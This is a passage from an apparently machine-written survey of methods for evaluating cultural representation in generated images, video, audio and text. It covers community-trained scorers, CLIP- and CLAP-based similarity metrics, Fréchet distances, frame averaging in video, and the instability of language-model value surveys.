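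| LLaVAScore | A multimodal model's rating of the match with the prompt | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Untuned Phi-4 | The scorer's base model without the lead's ratings | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | The lead's rating, as learned from examples | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The scorers came first in all three communities, and the ratings clearly helped, because the same model was useless without them. The lead over LLaVAScore is less certain, because it was not statistically significant in any community once the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The correlation of 0.22 for the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments is weak, with a standard error of 0.07. The untuned judge was also a small model, with 4.6 billion parameters. A much larger model that could look at some of the library's photographs might do better without any training, but the paper doesn't test this.

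The researchers also used the scorers to filter out pictures with a predicted rating below 4. The untuned model let through 95–100% of the pictures that the leads had rated 1 or 2. The Community Scorers reduced this to 20–50%, depending on the community, but kept only 69–90% of the pictures rated 4 or 5. The filters were not tested on the worst images, because people had removed those beforehand.

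The themes and the relationship with the organisation would carry over to video and audio. Many of the prompts would need only light editing. One describes a person with a white cane on a narrow, wet street, which would make a good clip. Another asks for a talking watch on a wrist, and a clip with sound could include the speech that a photograph leaves out.

The photographs would be less useful for video because they show what a white cane looks like but not how people move with it. In *Creating Disability Story Videos with Generative AI*, Niu, Clements and Kim (2026) list consistency and emotional expression among the things that matter when disabled people tell their stories in AI-made video. A single photograph can't show consistency over time. An organisation would need to collect clips or recordings and obtain consent again, since a voice can identify someone whose face isn't visible.

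The trained weights are the hardest part of the method to reuse for other media. Before training, the team removed the parts of Phi-4-multimodal that process audio, so a Community Scorer can't score sound. Somebody could run it on separate frames of a video, but it would ignore their order, and nobody has checked its scores on frames. The base model does accept audio, and retraining takes two to three and a half hours on one graphics processor, but collecting the exemplars and ratings takes much more work. The method has also spread to another community. Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation* describes two collections of pictures of people with limb differences and prosthetics, made with the prosthetics company Ottobock.

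### How long 300 ratings would take

The scorers' accuracy levelled off at about 300 ratings, and the scorer for one community that supplied fewer was unreliable. The following estimate shows how long it would take to collect 300 ratings in other modalities. It assumes 15 seconds to decide on each rating, plus the time needed to play the output.

| Output | Playing time | Time per rating | 300 ratings by one person | 300 ratings by each of five people |
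|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still image | None | 15 seconds | 75 minutes | About 6 hours |
| 8-second clip, watched twice | 16 seconds | 31 seconds | 155 minutes | About 13 hours |
| 30-second excerpt of a song | 30 seconds | 45 seconds | 225 minutes | About 19 hours |
| Three-minute song | 180 seconds | 195 seconds | About 16 hours | About 81 hours |

Scoring short clips takes roughly twice as much work as scoring images, a small addition to three months of consultation. Whole songs take 13 times as long as images, or about two full working days without a break. Excerpts would save most of that time, but a rater who hears only 30 seconds would miss a wedding song turning into something else later on. The estimate also assumes that 300 examples is the right number for every modality. A clip or a song can have more kinds of errors than a picture, so a scorer may need more examples, and only a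 new learning curve would show how many.

### One designated rater or a panel

Training on one person's ratings could capture that person's taste rather than the community's, but the team reasonably argues that the leads were not giving their private opinions. One Kenyan organisation, which represents more than 3,000 learners, held a workshop for 16 people with vision impairments, then consulted more than 50 community members on field trips to urban and rural schools. Its lead could then say what the community wanted to see, such as learners with their hands correctly placed on a device and blind pupils studying beside sighted ones. Averaging the views of people who had not taken part in these discussions could reopen questions that the community had already settled.

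A panel isn't automatically fairer. In Kiden and colleagues' Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture demeaning, but two men did not, so a majority vote would have overruled her.

The same leads provided the ratings used to train and test the scorers, so the correlations measure only how well a model predicts one person's ratings. Other members might disagree with that person, and Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that power relations between organisations and their members may vary.

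One lead also re-rated some pictures after six months. The two rounds agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, of 0.54. The team attributes the changes to sharper judgement, because on the second viewing the lead noticed faults such as a blindfold on a blind person. If so, the first round contained oversights that a second rater might have caught, and a model trained on such ratings would learn them too.

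One solution is to train the scorer on the lead's ratings and ask several other members to rate the test images. Under the same assumptions, rating 100 images would take each member 25 minutes, whereas rating 100 three-minute songs would take over five hours. The lead would also need new authority to judge another modality, because the existing authority came from conversations about photographs, in which members had no reason to discuss how they want to sound.

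### Knowledge that nobody could put into words

Rubrics depend on people being able to say what they want. Some of Qadri and colleagues' participants could only say "there's a vibe", and a participant in Kiden and colleagues' workshops found all the generated images "kind of off" but couldn't explain why. A rating from 1 to 5 requires no explanation, so a scorer trained on ratings could in principle learn what a rubric leaves out.

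Overall ratings also let judges weigh a picture's flaws against its strengths. The Kenyan lead would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a learner using a braille device in an inclusive classroom, even if the device was slightly wrong. Under the UK rubric, any notetaker with invalid braille fails, however good the rest of the picture is. The Kenyan community was judging a scene and the UK community an object, but the Kenyan lead could not have expressed this view with an all-or-nothing checklist.

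However, it is hard to tell what a trained scorer has learned. When image quality was poor, the leads could not consistently judge representation separately from it, and the team had deliberately chosen generators of differing quality. A scorer could therefore raise its correlation by recognising the weakest generator's style. The low scores of HPSv2, which reflects general preferences among images, suggest that image quality alone doesn't explain the ratings. Calculating tau separately for each generator's images would be a better test. This would also be important for video clips and songs, where flicker or muffled sound could reveal a weak generator.

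Written criteria are easier to dispute and act on than numerical ratings. Johnson and colleagues' markers showed that the Mridangams from GPT Image-1 failed mainly because of added decoration, while those from the other four generators all lacked the black membrane. A developer can see what to fix from these results, but not from a rating of 2 out of 5.

For a modality that nobody has studied, it makes sense to collect both overall ratings and the reasons for them. Evaluators could rate each output first and then give whatever reasons they can, and the team could turn recurring reasons into criteria. If outputs that meet every criterion still get low ratings, the list is missing something, and the team could discuss those outputs with the evaluators.

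## Similarity scores from pretrained encoders

Similarity scores don't need people from the community, whereas workshops, rubrics and trained scorers all do, at least at the start. An evaluator passes the prompt and the output through a pretrained encoder and compares the embeddings. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) reported processing about 4,000 pairs a minute on one consumer graphics card. Researchers have carried these scores over from images to video and audio more directly than any other part of an evaluation, because the formula doesn't have to change.

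### One formula and several encoders

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for pictures and one for text. Its developers at OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures and captions from the web, adjusting it until a picture and its own caption produced similar embeddings and mismatched pairs produced dissimilar ones. This is called contrastive learning. In the version that Hessel and colleagues used, each embedding has 512 numbers. If **c** is the embedding of the text and **v** that of the picture, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

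cos(**c**, **v**) = (**c** · **v**) / (‖**c**‖ ‖**v**‖)

CLIPScore stretches this number and removes negative values:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

The team multiplied the cosine by 2.5 only to spread the scores between 0 and 1, since the cosines they saw fell between roughly 0 and 0.4. A cosine of 0.3 becomes 0.75. Other researchers often report the plain cosine.

Hessel and colleagues built CLIPScore to judge captions that a model had written for real photographs. Before the metric was applied to video, evaluators of image generators had already repurposed it to judge how well a generated image matches a given text. The cosine is the same in both directions, but the human ratings that supported the metric were ratings of captions.

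For video, an evaluator replaces the picture encoder with one that takes in several frames of a clip. A common choice is ViCLIP. *InternVid* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes training it by the same contrastive method, on data from a collection of 234 million clips with automatically generated descriptions. For audio, the usual choice is CLAP, which has versions from the research group LAION and from Microsoft. All three scores are the cosine between the embeddings of a prompt and an output.

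Two papers can both report a ViCLIP score but have computed it with different models, because the same encoder design can be trained on different data. *LAION-BVD* (2026) trained the ViCLIP design on a different collection of clips from InternVid. With equal compute, the new version did 2.1 percentage points better than one trained on InternVid in tests of action recognition and video retrieval.

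### Distances between whole sets

A second family of metrics has no use for the prompt. The evaluator encodes a reference set of real items and a set of generated ones, and asks how far apart the two sets are. For each set, *μ* is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. The squared Fréchet distance is:

*d*² = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂))

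Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the root is a matrix square root. A lower distance is better. Again, only the encoder differs between media.

| Metric | Output | Usual encoder | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Still image | CLIP | One picture with its prompt |
| ViCLIP score | Video | ViCLIP | One clip with its prompt |
| CLAPScore | Audio | CLAP | One recording with its prompt |
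| Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) | Still image | Inception, an image classifier | Generated set with real set |
| Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) | Video | I3D, an action classifier | Generated set with real set |
| Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) | Audio | VGGish, an audio classifier | Generated set with real set |

One advantage of set distances for cultural evaluation is that they can reflect a pattern that no single picture contains. In the example of the bearded Pakistani men, a hypothetical encoder could produce just one number per picture, 1 for a beard and 0 for none. The formula would then reduce to (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)², where *σ* is the standard deviation. If 30% of the men in the reference photographs have beards, the reference set has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.46. A generated set in which every man has a beard has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation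 of 0, so the squared distance is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. If 30% of the generated men had beards, the distance would be 0.

The example works only because the invented encoder records beards and the invented photographs show them in the right proportion. A real encoder would mix beards with hundreds of other features, and the evaluator would get a single distance that doesn't show which features caused it. The choice of reference set is also a cultural decision. A generator that produced excellent South Indian classical music would get a poor FAD against a reference set of Western pop.

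Kader and Karmaker (2025), in *A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation*, describe further weaknesses of FAD. Small reference sets bias it, and researchers still disagree about which encoder and reference set to use. It also assumes that embeddings follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, but those of real audio often don't. Suppose a community's songs are either slow laments or fast dances. A generated set spread around a medium tempo could have the same mean and variance as the real one, and so a distance of zero, even though many of its pieces would be too fast for a lament and too slow for a dance. Two newer metrics, Kernel Audio Distance and MAUVE Audio Divergence, drop the Gaussian assumption and agree better with listeners' preferences, but they still need an encoder and a reference set.

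A third kind of metric measures variety within the generated set. In *Beyond Aesthetics*, Kannen, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) introduced CUBE, an early cultural benchmark covering food, landmarks and art from eight countries. They had people rate the pictures for cultural accuracy because they considered FID and similar metrics inadequate for this, since the underlying models were trained on data with too little cultural variety. To measure diversity, they adapted the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. They match each of eight pictures to the cultural artefact it most resembles, then treat two pictures as alike if they share, for example, a country. Eight pictures spread evenly over four countries count as four distinct items, which gives a score of 0.5 after division by eight. They then multiply this score by the pictures' average quality score.

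The arithmetic could be applied to songs or clips fairly easily, since it uses labels such as "Brazil" rather than pixels. The linking step is harder to transfer because it relies on automatic similarity scores and a model's labels, and Kannen and colleagues warn that the model may not recognise many of the artefacts.

### How the scores do on pictures

Hessel and colleagues, who developed CLIPScore, compared it with people's choices between two captions of a photograph. When one caption was wrong, the metric matched the majority's choice 99.3% of the time. When both were correct and written by people, it matched 56.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It also did worse than some older metrics on news captions, which depend on context that isn't in the photograph. These results suggest that CLIPScore should be able to detect when an image shows something other than a sari,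 but is less likely to distinguish an acceptable sari from one that a Marathi speaker would want.

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on cultural pictures. It covers Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa. GPT-4o wrote prompts based on statements in the Cultural Atlas, an educational resource about customs and values, and the team kept those that at least two of three local annotators recognised as a scene from their culture. This left 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, family, religion and important dates. Four generators (Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5, Imagen 3 and GPT-Image) produced 3,637 pictures, fewer than four per prompt because safety filters blocked some requests. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture.

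The raters considered both explicit elements, which are named in the prompt, and implicit ones, which anyone who knows the subject would expect. In a prompt for a bride and groom at a Hindu wedding, the couple are explicit elements, and the sacred fire and the priest are implicit ones. Raters gave less than full marks for the match with the prompt in 44% of cases. Of these, 50% involved only explicit elements, 31% only implicit ones and 18% both.

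Nayak and colleagues then compared seven automatic metrics with the ratings, using Spearman's rank correlation. UnifiedReward, a multimodal model trained on people's judgements of outputs, had the highest correlation on prompt match, at 0.31. VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o for a score and a reason, reached 0.30. The human raters correlated with one another at only 0.38, so 0.31 is closer to the practical maximum than it seems. CLIPScore performed poorly throughout, which disagreement among the raters does not explain, and it also agreed poorly with the leads of the three disability communities.

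A judge can agree with human raters on a score but disagree about what is wrong. When the team compared VIEScore's reasons with those of the raters, the average overlap was 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5. Giving GPT-4o the instructions written for human raters raised the correlation only from 0.30 to 0.32. Training helped more. UnifiedReward's base model reached 0.17 before it was trained as a judge, and none of that training specifically targeted culture. Newer judges may well do better still, but CLIPScore won't change until someone replaces its encoder.

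A prompt-matching score is probably less accurate for some countries than for others. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of raters' comments concerned things named in the prompt. In Japan and Iran only about a third did, and the rest concerned missing rituals, clothes or settings. CLIPScore compares a picture with the words of the prompt, so a sacred fire could raise the score of a wedding picture only if CLIP had learned to associate such fires with the phrase "Hindu wedding" during training. A ranking of generators by CLIPScore may therefore reflect German raters' complaints better than Japanese raters' complaints, although Nayak and colleagues did not report the metric's correlation for each country.

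Even a metric that matched the human ratings perfectly could miss stereotypes. Raters saw only one picture per prompt from each generator, which the team acknowledges makes stereotypes hard to identify.

### Five frames from a video

In *When Cultures Move*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied CLIP to video without changing the encoder. Their benchmark, MAVEN, has 243 prompts that combine a person, an action and a place from Chinese, American and Romanian culture. In 81 prompts all three come from the same culture, and in 162 each comes from a different one, as in "an American person eating dumplings at Bran Castle". The team used CogVideoX-5B to generate four five-second videos for each prompt, one from the original wording and three from versions to which language models had added cultural detail, for a total of 972 videos.

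To score a video, the researchers write four short statements, about the country, the person, the action and the place. They take five evenly spaced frames and average each frame's similarity with a statement *s*:

score = [cos(*f*₁, *s*) + cos(*f*₂, *s*) + cos(*f*₃, *s*) + cos(*f*₄, *s*) + cos(*f*₅, *s*)] / 5

The score is an average, so it doesn't depend on the order of the frames. If the five similarities are 0.30, 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, the score is 0.26. It stays the same if the clip is played backwards or its frames are put in any other order. A clip that shows a single still picture with a similarity of 0.26 gets the same score.

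One CulturalFrames prompt asks for visitors removing their shoes before they enter a Hindu temple. Played in reverse, a clip of this would show people backing out of the temple and putting their shoes on. A viewer would notice at once, but the score would not change. The same is true of any ritual shown in reverse. A better picture encoder can't fix this, because the averaging comes after encoding and discards the order of the frames.

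The metric also samples only five frames, so it ignores roughly seven in eight frames of a five-second video, which has about 40 at eight frames a second. In an egg contest at Nauroz, the moment when one egg breaks could easily fall between two samples. The score suits places better, since a castle, for example, usually stays in view.

Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of a model judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using Pearson correlation. This measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The ranges cover the four ways of preparing the prompts.

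| Statement about | Correlation between CLIP and the judge |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.61 to 0.66 |
| The action | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| The place | 0.40 to 0.71 |
| The country overall | Near zero |

They conclude that CLIP is a useful proxy for the person, the action and the place. But the judge received only the middle frame of the five. CLIP and the judge often agree about what is in a still, but this can't show that either one measures movement or sequence, because neither CLIP nor the judge had any information about the order of the frames. Nobody from China, the United States or Romania rated the videos, which the team lists as a limitation.

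For places, the correlation was 0.71 with the original prompts but only 0.40 to 0.52 with the enriched ones. The best enrichment method raised the overall CLIP score by 4.6%, to 0.250, and the judge's score by 38%, to 3.61 out of 5. These percentages are not comparable, because the scales have different ranges and starting points. Li and colleagues infer that CLIP underestimates fine cultural detail. The judge may instead overrate elaborate scenes, since enrichment also made the prompts longer. Deciding between these explanations would require human ratings.

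*Bridging Text and Video Generation* (2025), a survey of text-to-video systems, makes the general criticism that metrics designed for still images don't measure a video's consistency over time. One remedy is to measure the similarity of neighbouring frames, and VBench, a widely used test suite for video generators, includes scores of this sort. *WorldJen* (2026) ran six current generators on 50 prompts and found that VBench's consistency scores were nearly all between 0.97 and 0.99, so they hardly separate the generators any more. Comparing neighbouring frames also wouldn't detect a ritual shown in reverse. The similarity of frame 1 to frame 2 equals that of frame 2 to frame 1, so the average over neighbouring pairs is the same in both directions.

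ViCLIP is more promising in this respect because it encodes several frames together, so its embedding can change when their order does. It may not change enough, however, because contrastive training rewards an encoder for matching clips with descriptions, and an encoder can match most descriptions, such as "people at a temple", without using the order of the frames. Evaluators could easily test this by reversing their own clips and scoring them again.

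### Audio encoders and unfamiliar music

CLAPScore agrees only weakly with listeners' judgements, even when culture is not being tested. *Human-CLAP* (2025) compared it with listeners' ratings of how well 2,405 recordings matched their descriptions. Spearman's correlation was 0.280 with LAION's encoder and 0.278 with Microsoft's. *RELATE* (2025) trained a model to predict such ratings. The model beat both encoders in most categories of sound, by a particularly large margin for music. Kader and Karmaker note that CLAP was not made specifically for music, and that encoders trained on more music perform better.

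In *Universal Music Representations?*, Papaioannou, Benetos and Potamianos (2025) tested how five encoders handle different musical traditions, using six collections. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict tags, such as genre or instrument, from its embeddings. They report ROC-AUC, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a recording with a given tag above one without it. Guessing would score 50%.

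CLAP-Music, a LAION encoder trained only on music, scored 80.07% on MagnaTagATune, a Western collection, but 61.47% on Carnatic music, the classical tradition of southern India. The table compares it with Qwen2-Audio, the largest encoder in the study, and with a small network that the same team had earlier trained from scratch on each collection.

| Collection | Small network | CLAP-Music | CLAP-Music minus small network | Qwen2-Audio |
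|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagnaTagATune (Western) | 91.23 | 80.07 | −11.16 | 91.17 |
| FMA-medium (Western) | 88.89 | 77.42 | −11.47 | 96.60 |
| Lyra (Greek folk) | 80.97 | 64.18 | −16.79 | 86.44 |
| Turkish makam | 86.96 | 77.31 | −9.65 | 86.64 |
| Hindustani | 84.77 | 68.69 | −16.08 | 88.45 |
| Carnatic | 73.92 | 61.47 | −12.45 | 82.22 |

Papaioannou and colleagues attribute the falling scores to training data dominated by Western music. But the small network's score also fell by 17 points between the first collection and the last, almost as much as CLAP-Music's, even though the small network had trained on Carnatic recordings. The collections have different tags, and the Carnatic ones may just be harder to predict. Compared with the small network, CLAP-Music does worst on Greek folk and Hindustani music, while Qwen2-Audio has its biggest lead on Carnatic. A second experiment, in which the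 encoders had only three examples of each tag, gives better evidence of a Western bias, because Qwen2-Audio clearly beat the small network only on the two Western collections.

For anyone who wants to use CLAP-Music as a metric, the low score matters more than its cause. The classifier used the same embedding that a CLAPScore would use and was trained on labelled Carnatic recordings, yet it put the right recording first only about six times in ten. Plain cosine similarity with a prompt has no such training, so it is unlikely to do better.

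The choice of version also makes a large difference. CLAP-Music&Speech, which has an audio encoder the same size as CLAP-Music's but was also trained on speech, averaged 86.78% over the six collections, against 71.52% for CLAP-Music. It still did much worse on Carnatic music (76.51%) than on MagnaTagATune (91.77%), even after the team had fine-tuned part of it on each collection. Papers that report "CLAP similarity" for Indian music should therefore name the version they used.

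### Why the encoder's blind spots become the metric's

A metric of this kind works only with embeddings. If an encoder gives two outputs the same embedding, they get the same score for every prompt, and replacing one with the other leaves every Fréchet distance unchanged. Something similar holds if the embeddings are merely close. When **x** and **y** are the embeddings of two outputs and **t** is that of the prompt, all scaled to length 1, then:

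|cos(**t**, **x**) − cos(**t**, **y**)| ≤ ‖**x** − **y**‖

If an encoder places images of a Marathi sari and a northern one 0.01 apart, no prompt can separate their scores by more than 0.01. Using more prompts and images would make the average score more precise but would not raise that limit.

An encoder can also detect a difference between two images but give the higher score to the wrong one. CLIP learned from images and captions on the web. If most pictures captioned as showing Pakistani men show men with beards, a bearded man will tend to match the prompt "a Pakistani man" better than a clean-shaven one. Images that fit the stereotype participants objected to would then score higher. A generator may share the error. Stable Diffusion 3.5 encodes prompts partly with CLIP's text encoders, so CLIPScore is not a fully independent check on it.

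It can be hard to tell whether a gap lies in the generator or in the encoder. Nayak and colleagues used CLIP to plot Imagen 3's pictures and found that pictures of Asian countries formed separate clusters, while pictures of countries in other regions overlapped. They concluded that the generator fails to make the other countries distinctive. But CLIP could produce the same plot if it were poor at telling Chile from Brazil. Raters in Europe and South America also struggled to find anything specific to their country in the pictures, which is evidence that the gap lies in the generator.

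An evaluator can check a metric for blind spots before relying on it by asking community members for pairs of outputs that they can easily tell apart, one right and one wrong. For the prompt "a Marathi sari", the pair could be a Marathi sari and a northern one. Other pairs could be a rubab and a guitar, or a ritual and the same ritual reversed. If the metric scores the right output higher in only about half of the pairs, it does no better than chance. A few dozen pairs would be enough to identify the worst encoders, and collecting them would take a community much less time than providing the 300 ratings needed to train a scorer.

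## Text: portraying a culture without showing it

An image generator given the prompt "a wedding in Lahore" has to fill the whole frame. If it draws a bride facing the viewer, it must give her a face, a skin tone, a dress of some colour and a setting. A language model can answer the same prompt with "They married in Lahore in March, and her brother cried through the speeches." This sentence mentions a wedding, a city and a family, but no clothes, food, faces or religion.

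### Forced and optional detail

A detail is forced if the medium can't leave it open and optional otherwise, though this is a matter of degree. A picture of a couple can show only their hands, while a story with several characters usually has to name some of them. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, asked six models for children's stories aimed at 193 nationalities. In GPT-3.5's stories, many of the words that set one country apart were first names, such as Amir for Afghan children and Oliver for British ones. Which details are forced also depends on the language. In Urdu, "I laughed" has one form for a man and another for a woman, so a narrator who says it has to reveal their gender, which an English narrator can leave out.

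The simplest method of evaluating images, counting visible attributes, does not work for text because a story can leave those attributes out. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a system gives too many Pakistani grooms a beard. In ten pictures that show the groom's face, seven of the grooms have beards, so the share is 70%. In ten stories, two mention a beard, one describes the groom as clean-shaven and seven do not mention facial hair. The evaluator could calculate the share as two in ten or two in three, but neither is comparable with 70%, because readers are left to imagine whether the other seven grooms have beards.

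The details a text mentions are also a biased sample of the culture, since writers tend to mention what they think readers will find notable. An author from Lahore who writes for neighbours may leave out the bride's red dress because those readers would assume it. A story full of cultural details can therefore be a sign that the writer is an outsider. One participant told Bhagat and colleagues, "I would say the writer is not from India", because the stories relied on things the culture is known for abroad. Those stories would have gained points on a checklist that counts cultural markers.

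If pictures have to include specific details more often than text does, they should also contain errors more often. In the illustrated stories that Ochieng and colleagues tested, community members judged 26% of the image regions they marked to be culturally out of place, compared with 14% of the text passages. However, the stories used only one image generator, which may have been weaker than the language models.

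### When silence counts as erasure

The same wedding story with no mention of religion can be judged in three ways. The omission may be neutral if no reader had a reason to expect religion. If readers from Lahore did expect it, then religion is missing. If the omission continues a pattern of making some group or history invisible, it is erasure, which is a more serious charge.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of erasure harm with six parts, each of which an evaluator has to fill in. The table applies it to an invented case, in which a model summarises a news report about a Christian couple's wedding in Lahore as "a Pakistani couple celebrated with their families".

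| Part | What the evaluator specifies | The wedding summary |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what disappears | The couple's Christianity |
| Object of analysis | Where to look for the erasure | The summary |
| Background conditions | Patterns that the output should not repeat | Media that treat "Pakistani" as meaning Muslim |
| Base knowledge | What the output should reflect | The news report |
| Alternative | A better output | "A Christian couple celebrated with their families" |
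| De-emphasis | How the output plays down the target | It drops the word "Christian" |

The open prompt is much harder to fill in, because its base knowledge is everything anyone knows about weddings in Lahore, and thousands of different stories would be acceptable alternatives. One story about a Muslim couple erases nobody, but a thousand stories with no Christian couple might erase Christians. Liu and colleagues observe that researchers often define erasure by such patterns, but argue that one output can sometimes be enough. Their example is a summary that reads "He then died in an officer-involved shooting" instead of "police officers shot and killed him". Both versions mention the police, so counting mentions would not distinguish them, even though the first hides who fired.

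Rewriting is easier to evaluate than storytelling because the evaluator can compare the output with the user's draft and see what was lost. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) examined 22,350 AI rewrites of texts in different varieties of English. On average, the models removed 10.26% of the cultural markers. Politeness conventions, honorifics and words that mark relationships disappeared 1.9 times as often as vocabulary items, and the worst model erased 5.9 times as much as the best. Instructing the models to preserve the markers cut the losses by 29%. Not every loss is a harm, since some writers may want a more standard text.

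The same paper gives a reason to distrust similarity scores for text. Rewrites often lost markers even when they scored above 0.7 for similarity of meaning, and similarity accounted for only about 6% of the variation in marker loss (R² = 0.061). Bhatt and Diaz had a related problem when they compared stories by their embeddings. The software replaced many culturally relevant words with a placeholder for unknown words, and texts that looked different to a reader got similar embeddings.

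### Knowing the facts and writing the story

Researchers describe three kinds of language model tests as "cultural". In knowledge tests, the model answers factual questions, such as which dish people serve at a festival. In value surveys, it answers opinion questions, such as how important religion is. In representation tests, it writes something, and evaluators judge how the text portrays people and places. Only representation tests measure the same thing as cultural evaluations of images.

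Bhagat and colleagues tested knowledge and representation on the same material. After developing their list of errors, they recruited 108 people from 71 places in India to read 540 stories written by six models. The stories were about 1,000 words long, in English and 13 Indian languages, and each was set in a place its reader knew well. Readers highlighted and explained every fault they found. They found at least one fault in 88% of the stories, and an average of 5.42 per story.

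The team then used GPT-4.1 to turn the complaints into questions, and people checked and corrected the results. In one story, pakhala, a dish of fermented rice, was served at a wedding in Odisha. That became a question about which of three Odia dishes people don't typically serve at wedding feasts. The models answered 76.9% of the English questions correctly. The average was still about 76% when each model answered only the questions drawn from faults in its own stories.

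Bhagat and colleagues conclude that most of the faults occur because the models fail to apply what they know. But the quiz probably overstates how much knowledge the models can use. A question about wedding dishes indicates that the menu matters, which the story prompt did not, and a model guessing among three dishes would be right a third of the time. About half of the English questions required a one-word answer, though, which is hard to guess. A high score on a knowledge test is therefore poor evidence that a model's stories will be accurate.

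Bhatt and Diaz tested whether countries with similar values also get similar generated stories. For each nationality, they ranked all other countries by how similar the stories were, and again by how similar people's values were in two large surveys. Kendall's tau between the rankings was slightly positive with one survey and slightly negative with the other. They infer that even a model that reproduced every country's survey answers perfectly might not write well for people in those countries. This evidence is weakened by their measure of similarity, which counts shared words. Two countries with the same values could get similar plots but still score as dissimilar because the heroes have different names.

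### Unstable answers about values

A more basic problem with value surveys is that the answers may depend on the form of the question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, so reversing the options could make a model seem to match a different country.

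They also revisited a finding by other researchers that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some of 11 countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. The four-point scale forces GPT-4o to state a preference, much as a picture forces a model to show details it could leave out of text. The five-point result doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no preference, since a slight one could disappear when a neutral answer is available. Reporting either result alone would therefore be misleading.

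Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tried to measure the size of the problem. They gave 12 models ten questions from a survey that researchers use to place countries on a "cultural map", and calculated for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the instructions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 usable cases (42%). Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between countries. Yet all ten models that could be placed fell in the self-expression half of the map, as earlier studies of Western bias had found. So a model's broad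 region on the map seems fairly reliable, but not its exact position.

σ_culture measures differences between models, not between human cultures, so the ratio would be high even with little noise if all the models gave nearly the same answers. The ratio also applies to a single run of the survey, and averaging over many wordings would reduce the noise.

Two papers from late 2026 found steadier answers on other questionnaires. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded all 18 items of a questionnaire and gave them to eight models ten times each. The new average scores correlated with the old ones at 0.99. That correlation may partly reflect all the models scoring higher on certain scales than on others, but the average difference between old and new scores was also small, at 0.15 scale points. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026)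 reworded 62 political statements and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between the old and new answers in English, Spanish and French. Changing the language had effects that remained after rewording. For example, Mistral Large's score on the economic axis shifted by about 1.5 points between two of the languages with either wording.

Neither paper repeats the tests by Khan and colleagues, who say their results don't make such surveys fundamentally invalid. Together, the studies suggest averaging results over several wordings and reporting the language used. Even a stable average would describe only what a model answers when asked for an opinion. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues compared three ways of probing a model's values and found that the results only weakly matched its behaviour in situations where those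 values mattered.

### What generated prose leaves out

Counting errors in stories favours models whose stories contain little detail. Bhagat and colleagues also counted culturally specific items, such as foods, clothes and rituals, with the help of GPT-4. Readers rated each story from 1 to 5 for how relatable it was.

| Model | Errors per story | Culturally specific items per story | Share of items misrepresented | Relatability |
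|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 | 45.7 | 8.6% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9 | 87.1 | 4.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.2 | 73.5 | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8 | 75.9 | 8.3% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 6.5 | 62.0 | 10.9% | 2.8 |
| Aya 32B | 7.8 | 69.6 | 11.4% | 2.7 |

Llama made the fewest errors per story, but it also included the fewest cultural items and got a larger share of them wrong than Gemini did. Readers clearly preferred Gemini's stories. Across all the stories, the number of errors correlated only modestly with relatability (−0.27). These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a model can do well on any evaluation that counts only errors by including few cultural items. Dividing the errors by the number of items helps, although a model could still score perfectly by mentioning a single dish that is hard to get wrong.

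Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) studied omission directly in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*. They asked Google's PaLM for 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and three raters marked which themes each one covered. Culture came up in 21.42% of the descriptions of African cities, significantly less often than for Europe or the Americas. One of the five prompts asked about the city's culture outright, so a model that discussed culture whenever that prompt asked for it, but never otherwise, would have scored 20%. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions covered culture least often were in Africa or Asia.

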